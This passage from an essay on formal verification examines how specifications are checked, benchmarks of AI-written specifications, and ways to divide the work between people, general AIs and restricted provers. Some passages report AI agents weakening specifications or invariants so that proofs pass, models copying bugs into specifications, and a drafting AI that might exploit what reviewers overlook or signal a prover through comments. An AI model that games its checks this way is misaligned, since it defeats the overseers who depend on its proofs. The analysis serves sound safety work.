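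Proving expected consequences covers all inputs at once. A good sorting specification should imply that the first number in R is the smallest in A. The first four conditions don't imply this, since they allow 3, 3, 3 for the list 3, 1, 3. The most demanding consequence is that only one result is possible. Let Q(x, y) mean that the specification accepts the result y for the input x. For every permitted input x, the prover has to show that

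Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂) together imply y₁ = y₂

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) call a specification strong if it allows exactly one result for each permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. They examined 3,910 small verified functions from two public collections. For each, they either proved the specification strong or produced a second program that also met it but gave a different result. They found that 3,323 specifications were weak. One function was supposed to compute the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 met it.

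In one of the collections, people had labelled 218 specifications as strong or weak. Silva and colleagues found that 20 of these labels were incorrect, and 19 of the 20 were weak specifications that people had called strong. Readers in the experiments showed the same tendency to approve.

A specification can be strong enough to allow only one result and still be wrong, like the one that demands decreasing order. It may also be weak on purpose, as seL4's was when it left the choice of thread open. The test finds open choices, but people have to decide which ones are mistakes.

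To check for a vacuous specification, people can ask for an example that meets all the assumptions, as with seL4's invariants, but the example has to be typical. The empty list meets the faulty assumption that every number in a list differs from every number in it, including itself, but asking for a list of three numbers would expose the mistake. Likewise, the first crash-safety theorem for xv6 made an assumption that could be met, but not after a real power failure. Silva and colleagues also have their tool try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. Finding one proves that the specification is vacuous, but the tool may fail to find one that exists.

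If someone deliberately breaks the code and the proof still goes through, the specification fails to require the behavior that was broken. In an example from *MutDafny* (2025), deleting one block from a program makes it always return an empty list, but the program still passes verification. Silva and colleagues automated the search for such errors and used it to confirm 3,055 of their 3,323 weak specifications. Goldweber and colleagues instead make the specification slightly stricter. If the existing code still passes, they ask whether the original specification should have been stricter too.

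Neither technique will expose a requirement that is missing from both the code and the specification. seL4's early specification left out timing, and its code had no defence against timing leaks, so breaking the code could not have revealed them. The proof work has also been an obstacle for large systems, because when an old proof fails on altered code, someone has to find out whether the specification rules out the change or the proof only needs repair. AI provers could greatly reduce this work.

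The last method is to have two people write the specification independently and use a prover to check whether the two versions are equivalent. If they aren't, the prover can look for a result that only one version allows, and the writers can discuss it. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* compares AI-generated specifications with human ones in this way. Of 188 pairs, 150 were equivalent, and researchers examined the rest by hand. The method catches slips such as the copied 1,664, but not a misunderstanding that both writers share. An ordinary proof gives some of the same protection, because the code is also a description of what its author wanted.

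A restricted prover could help with all six methods:

| Method | Mainly catches | Misses | Restricted prover's part | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running it | Wrong results | Inputs nobody tries | Choose varied inputs and run them | Judge the results |
| Testing it | Bad results accepted, good ones rejected | Cases nobody tries | Generate cases | Say which results are good |
| Proving consequences | Incomplete or wrong conditions | Consequences nobody thinks of | Do the proofs | Choose most of the consequences |
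| Meeting the assumptions | Contradictions | Assumptions that leave only trivial cases | Find an example | Judge whether it is typical |
| Seeding errors | Incomplete conditions | Requirements missing from both code and specification | Make the changes and redo the proofs | Decide whether a change matters |
| Writing it twice | One writer's slips | Shared misunderstandings | Prove equivalence or find a difference | Write both versions |

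An AI that understands ordinary language can do more of this checking than a restricted prover, which cannot compare a formal specification with the English problem it came from. In *AxDafny* (2026), a language model made that comparison for 250 specifications and flagged 14 as not matching.

A prover could replace much of the reading with questions about examples. It could report that the four conditions for sorting allow 1, 1, 1 as a result for 3, 1, 3, instead of asking people to approve the conditions themselves. Anyone who knows what sorting means can reject that result without reading a formula. Siu and colleagues recommend research on this kind of help, such as showing examples beside a specification or asking people to choose between several versions, but they did not test either idea. When Kaufman and Murali asked ten programmers to think aloud, the programmers often used a failing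 example to confirm that an assertion was incorrect, but usually only after something else had made them suspicious. A prover that routinely looked for such examples could find them before a reader suspected a problem.

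## What happens when AI can write specifications too

Faster proving makes the specification a larger part of the work that remains, even if people write it exactly as before. Suppose the specification takes a share s of a project's labour, the proof takes the rest, and AI makes proving k times faster. A project that took one unit of labour now takes s + (1 − s)/k, so the speed-up is

1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

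This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much faster a computer gets when they speed up only one part of it. The table applies it to the lowest and highest shares in the seL4 project, about 3% for the abstract specification and 30% for the capDL model.

| Specification's share of labour | Speed-up if proving is 20 times faster | Specification's share afterwards | Speed-up if proving takes no labour |
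|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.7 | 38% | 33 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 90% | 3.3 |

In the 30% case, doubling the prover's speed again would raise the speed-up only from 3.0 to 3.1, while halving the work on the specification would raise it to 5.4. In the 3% case, improving the prover helps for longer, but once proving is about 32 times faster than by hand, the specification takes more labour than the proof. Each improvement in provers therefore gives people a stronger reason to have AI write the specification too.

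The formula treats s as fixed, but people who can get a proof quickly will revise their specifications more often. Suppose they make n revisions. Each costs people a fraction c of the original labour and makes the prover redo a fraction f of the proof. The project then takes

s + nc + (1 − s)(1 + nf)/k

With s = 3%, k = 20, and invented values of 0.5% for c (about three weeks' work on a project of seL4's size) and 10% for f, 20 revisions reduce the speed-up from 12.7 to 3.6. A prover that needed no labour would raise it only to 7.7. The project is still 11 times faster than a team that made all 20 revisions by hand. But such a team would have stopped revising much earlier, so most of the gain goes into a better specification instead of an earlier finish.

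### Specification as the bottleneck

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that as proofs became easy to produce, the challenge would move to defining the specification correctly. He expected that reading and writing specifications would still require expertise. He could also imagine AI agents translating between formal and ordinary language, and thought the risk of losing subtleties was manageable.

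Researchers who met in September 2025 at Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany, were more cautious about handing over this work. Chechik, Kang and colleagues report in *Specification Engineering* that participants expected writing and maintaining specifications to become an essential skill for software engineers. One working group wanted language models to generate and explain specifications but not to judge them, and thought people were still needed to choose among candidates. Another called it a bad idea for non-experts to describe a field formally with AI help, since they can't tell whether the result is right.

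A study presented at the seminar gave people and AI agents the same task, designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The agents wrote well-formed documents, but they settled details too early, let one mistake lead to others, and let the meanings of terms drift. The researchers called these documents "specifictions". The human participants reworked the problem until they knew what they meant, and only then formalized it.

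Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the bottleneck is checking specifications, because only the user can say whether one is right. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026), a roundtable report, likewise predicts that judging whether specifications capture what users want will become a defining human skill. On this view, AI may well write the specifications, but people who can tell good ones from bad are scarce.

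### How well AI writes specifications

In 2025, AI was still worse at writing proofs than specifications. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 189 small programming tasks in Lean, each described in English. With one attempt at each, the best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks, a specification that accepted the right results and rejected the wrong ones for 52.3%, and a valid proof for 4.9%. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) later used the same tasks but supplied the specifications and allowed up to 50 attempts at each proof. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote code and proved it correct for 15.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.1 did so for 18.5%. Provers have improved quickly since then, as the xv6 proof shows.

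*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most informative test of specification writing. It uses 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. An AI agent reads a problem and writes a formal specification of which inputs are allowed and which outputs are correct. A tool turns the specification into a program and runs it on an average of over 200 test cases per problem. Many of these come from contestants who were trying to break each other's solutions, so they cover the kinds of case that a careless specification gets wrong.

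Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. The three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had checked only that specifications accept what they should. Many of its specifications therefore failed only because they also accepted what they should have rejected, an error that a proof attempt wouldn't expose.

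Agarwal and colleagues also looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification, and found that it could write correct Python code for 153 of them, so it evidently understood most of the problems. Stating what counts as a solution is a separate skill, and the models had probably had far less training in it.

Scores depend heavily on how researchers check the specifications. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Rocq specifications for 164 Python problems. A specification passed only if an AI could prove that it accepted every correct example and could not prove that it accepted any incorrect one. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 28%, far below the 77.8% on Codeforces problems. But when the same AI tried to prove that specifications written by human experts accepted the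 correct examples, it succeeded for only 30% of them. The low score therefore reflects the prover's limits more than the quality of the specifications. A fairer criticism is that 22% of Gemini's specifications weren't valid Rocq.

Once an AI writes the specification, a valid proof also becomes weaker evidence that the software is right. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 AI-written files, each containing a specification, code and a proof. In one, a function should return a shortest list from a collection, but the specification requires only that the result be as short as the shortest list. Given [1, 2] and [3], it would allow [9], which isn't in the collection. Of the files that the verifier accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks: that the specification wasn't trivially true, that it handled known examples correctly, and that a tool could prove it equivalent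 to a reference specification. This figure is somewhat too low, because the tool may fail to prove an equivalence that holds. The researchers also picked out 61 of the 762 reference specifications for review and found likely defects in 36.

An AI that sees the code may also copy the code's mistakes into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 incorrect C programs, each with an English description of what it should do, without telling the models that the programs were wrong. A faithful specification should make the proof fail, but each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts, the incorrect program passed verification, and in 111 of those the specification had copied the bug. The researchers had switched off the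 models' step-by-step reasoning, so these results probably understate what the models could do.

The same study shows why an AI trying to complete a proof might be tempted to do this. One task was to count the cells in a diamond that grows one layer at a time. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, into the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately. When it also had the English description, it defined the count layer by layer, as the description did, and the automatic solvers couldn't complete the proof. The formula happened to be right, but if the code had used a wrong one, it would have been just as easy to prove that the code met the copied specification.

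All these tests use single functions, and contest problems come with unusually careful descriptions. None involves anything like seL4's definition of what a partition can observe. Stronger models have appeared since most of the tests and would probably score higher. AI can already write many simple specifications correctly, but nobody has shown that it can be left to write the trusted statements for a whole system.

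### Turning a wish into a task

Kumar and Garrabrant thought it would be difficult to automate the step from a vague aim to a precise task without a model of people, and better scores would not remove that difficulty. They also point out that explicit objectives tend to leave out things people care about. That is one reason developers want to give an AI a loose request and let it work out the details, which requires the AI to know more about people.

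Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number removed. Both readings make good specifications, and although logic can show that they differ, it can't show which one the user meant.

An AI could ask the user what they intend. TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a proposed result is right. Finding such an input requires no knowledge of people, so a restricted prover could also find one on which two candidate specifications differ.

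Coming up with the candidates is harder. A formula of 50 symbols, each chosen from 32, has 32⁵⁰ = 2²⁵⁰ possible forms. Even if every yes-or-no answer halved the possibilities, the user would need to answer about 250 questions, or somewhat fewer because many of the formulas are ungrammatical or equivalent, so writing the specification would be easier. TiCoder can work with only a few questions because its language model already reflects what people usually mean by a word like "duplicates".

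The difficulty doesn't affect every trusted statement equally. An AI without models of humans could in principle help build a hardware model from measurements like the ones Kaashoek and Zeldovich used to test theirs. It would have more trouble defining what xv6's commands may print, because those definitions record what people want from the system.

### Three ways to divide the work

People could write every trusted statement, leave the drafting to a general AI, or leave everything to it. The table compares these arrangements.

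| | People write all trusted statements; a restricted prover proves | A general AI drafts them; people approve; a restricted prover proves | One general AI does everything; people read the top-level theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labour | Writing and revising every trusted statement | Reviewing drafts and revisions | Reading one theorem, and ideally its definitions |
| Other costs | Developing a restricted prover | Developing a restricted prover and keeping the two AIs apart | Running the AI |
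| What people must check | That their statements say what they mean | That the AI's statements say what people mean | The same, and that the AI didn't adjust the theorem to suit the proof |
| What survives of the restriction | Nearly all of it | Its effect on the proof search and on reports of failure | Nothing, though the proof checker still rejects invalid proofs |

The case for having people write the specification is strongest when it is a small part of the work. If approving an AI's draft took a quarter as long as writing one, the greatest possible speed-up at a 3% share would rise from 33 times to 133 times. For seL4's abstract specification, that means one person-month instead of four, on a project that used to take 136. Three person-months is a modest amount of extra work to keep a general AI away from the statements that nothing else checks. At a 30% share, AI drafting would save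 more than a fifth of the original labour, which makes it much harder to justify having people write the specification themselves.

Writing a specification also helps people find out what they want. On xv6, several long failures happened because Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not yet fully understood the problem they were setting. Someone who approves a finished draft can miss such a gap, although people also make plenty of mistakes in specifications they write themselves.

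An AI-drafted specification suits people who know what they want but can't write it in Isabelle or Lean. They may approve statements they don't understand, though. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested one way to improve the approval step. A language model translates the specification into English without seeing the original request, and a second model compares the translation with the request. For example, a specification meant to remove the first element of a list removed the last instead. The error was clear in the translation, and the second model noticed it.

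The researchers scored this method by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of unfaithful ones it rejected. It scored between 88% and 93%, depending on the formal language, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that saw both texts. Part of the improvement came from better instructions, since the single model reached 83% to 89% when given the same list of harmless differences to ignore. Letting the translator see the request lowered the scores slightly. This is a small example of why audits should be independent, since a translation is a less useful check when what people hope to read can influence it. The method still accepted nearly 12% of the unfaithful specifications in Lean and more than 5% in Dafny, so it can't replace human approval.

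People can also approve examples instead of formulas. Lahiri reports a study of TiCoder in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time after accepting or rejecting a few proposed tests, compared with 40% without them. The study was small and concerned code rather than formal specifications, but the improvement is much larger than any achieved with English explanations.

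If a restricted prover picks the examples, the general AI that drafted the specification cannot control which ones people see. An AI judge is a weaker check. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that were known to be faulty.

Restricting the prover loses some of its purpose once a general AI drafts the statements, because that AI may know what reviewers overlook, and reviewers will read its work. But the general AI would have much less to do. On a project like xv6, it could work on a few thousand lines of trusted definitions in a closed environment and leave the rest to the restricted prover. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest deciding early whether an AI should model humans, and then modeling them very well or not at all. Two separate systems can each follow that advice, provided the drafting AI can't pass instructions to the prover,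 for example through comments or names.

Leaving everything to one general AI takes the least effort and is the only arrangement for which the tools already exist. The xv6 project came close to this, though its two researchers did far more than read the final theorem. A general AI can change the specification, the code and the proof together, without translating each question into formal terms for another system. But if the specification and the code are wrong in the same way, the proof will still be valid.

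Suppose an AI and a person each misunderstand 10% of requests. If the AI wrote the code and the person wrote the specification, both would misunderstand the same request 1% of the time, assuming their mistakes were independent. The proof would then succeed only if they had misunderstood it in the same way. If the AI wrote both and carried the same misunderstanding into each, up to 10% of its programs could be wrong and still have valid proofs. The Dagstuhl group raised this concern and suggested using different models to check each other. This helps less if the models learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

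Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, tested this arrangement on 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. The same model writes a specification and then the code, and it succeeds only if the specification covers every requirement and the code verifies against it. The specifications were a major bottleneck. More demanding specifications didn't always lead to more verified programs, because they gave the prover more to prove.

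An AI under pressure to finish can make its task easier by weakening the specification. *Specula* (2026) reports that agents modelling real systems sometimes weaken an invariant just to make the model match recorded runs. The xv6 agents similarly weakened their specifications when proofs were difficult. People who read only the top-level theorem will catch a change to its wording, but they may miss a change to a definition several levels down.

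### Competitors and shared components

The strategic objection to restricted provers gets stronger when AI can write specifications. As long as people write them, the speed-up in the seL4 examples is limited to a factor of 33 or 3.3, however good the prover becomes. A competitor who uses one general AI for everything is limited only by the time it takes to read a theorem, and may skip the reading. The competitor's speed advantage therefore grows as AI improves. A company that writes ordinary business software and changes its requirements every week is unlikely to accept the slower method for protection against a danger it has never seen.

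The best reply is that most software doesn't need the slower method. Many products depend on a few components, such as kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries. If 1,000 products use one kernel, four person-months of human specification work is about 40 minutes per product. A mistake in the specification would affect all 1,000, so extra care matters most there. These components also change less often than the software that depends on them, so their specifications need fewer revisions. A kernel that reliably isolates programs can also limit the damage from software that a general AI wrote and nobody examined closely.

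The cost of developing a restricted prover is harder to spread, because years of research would come before the first finished component. Someone would have to fund that research while general provers were already available. The most likely funders are governments and foundations that care about what else a powerful prover might do.

Sharing a verified component is also harder than sharing code. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, from the verification company Galois, argues for common verified infrastructure, including compilers and operating systems, although it doesn't discuss restricted AI. It notes that researchers have produced dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of C alone. A theorem about a shared kernel stated in one of these descriptions can't be used directly in a proof based on another. Someone has to restate it, and unless a prover shows that the two versions agree,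 everyone who relies on the kernel has one more trusted statement to read.
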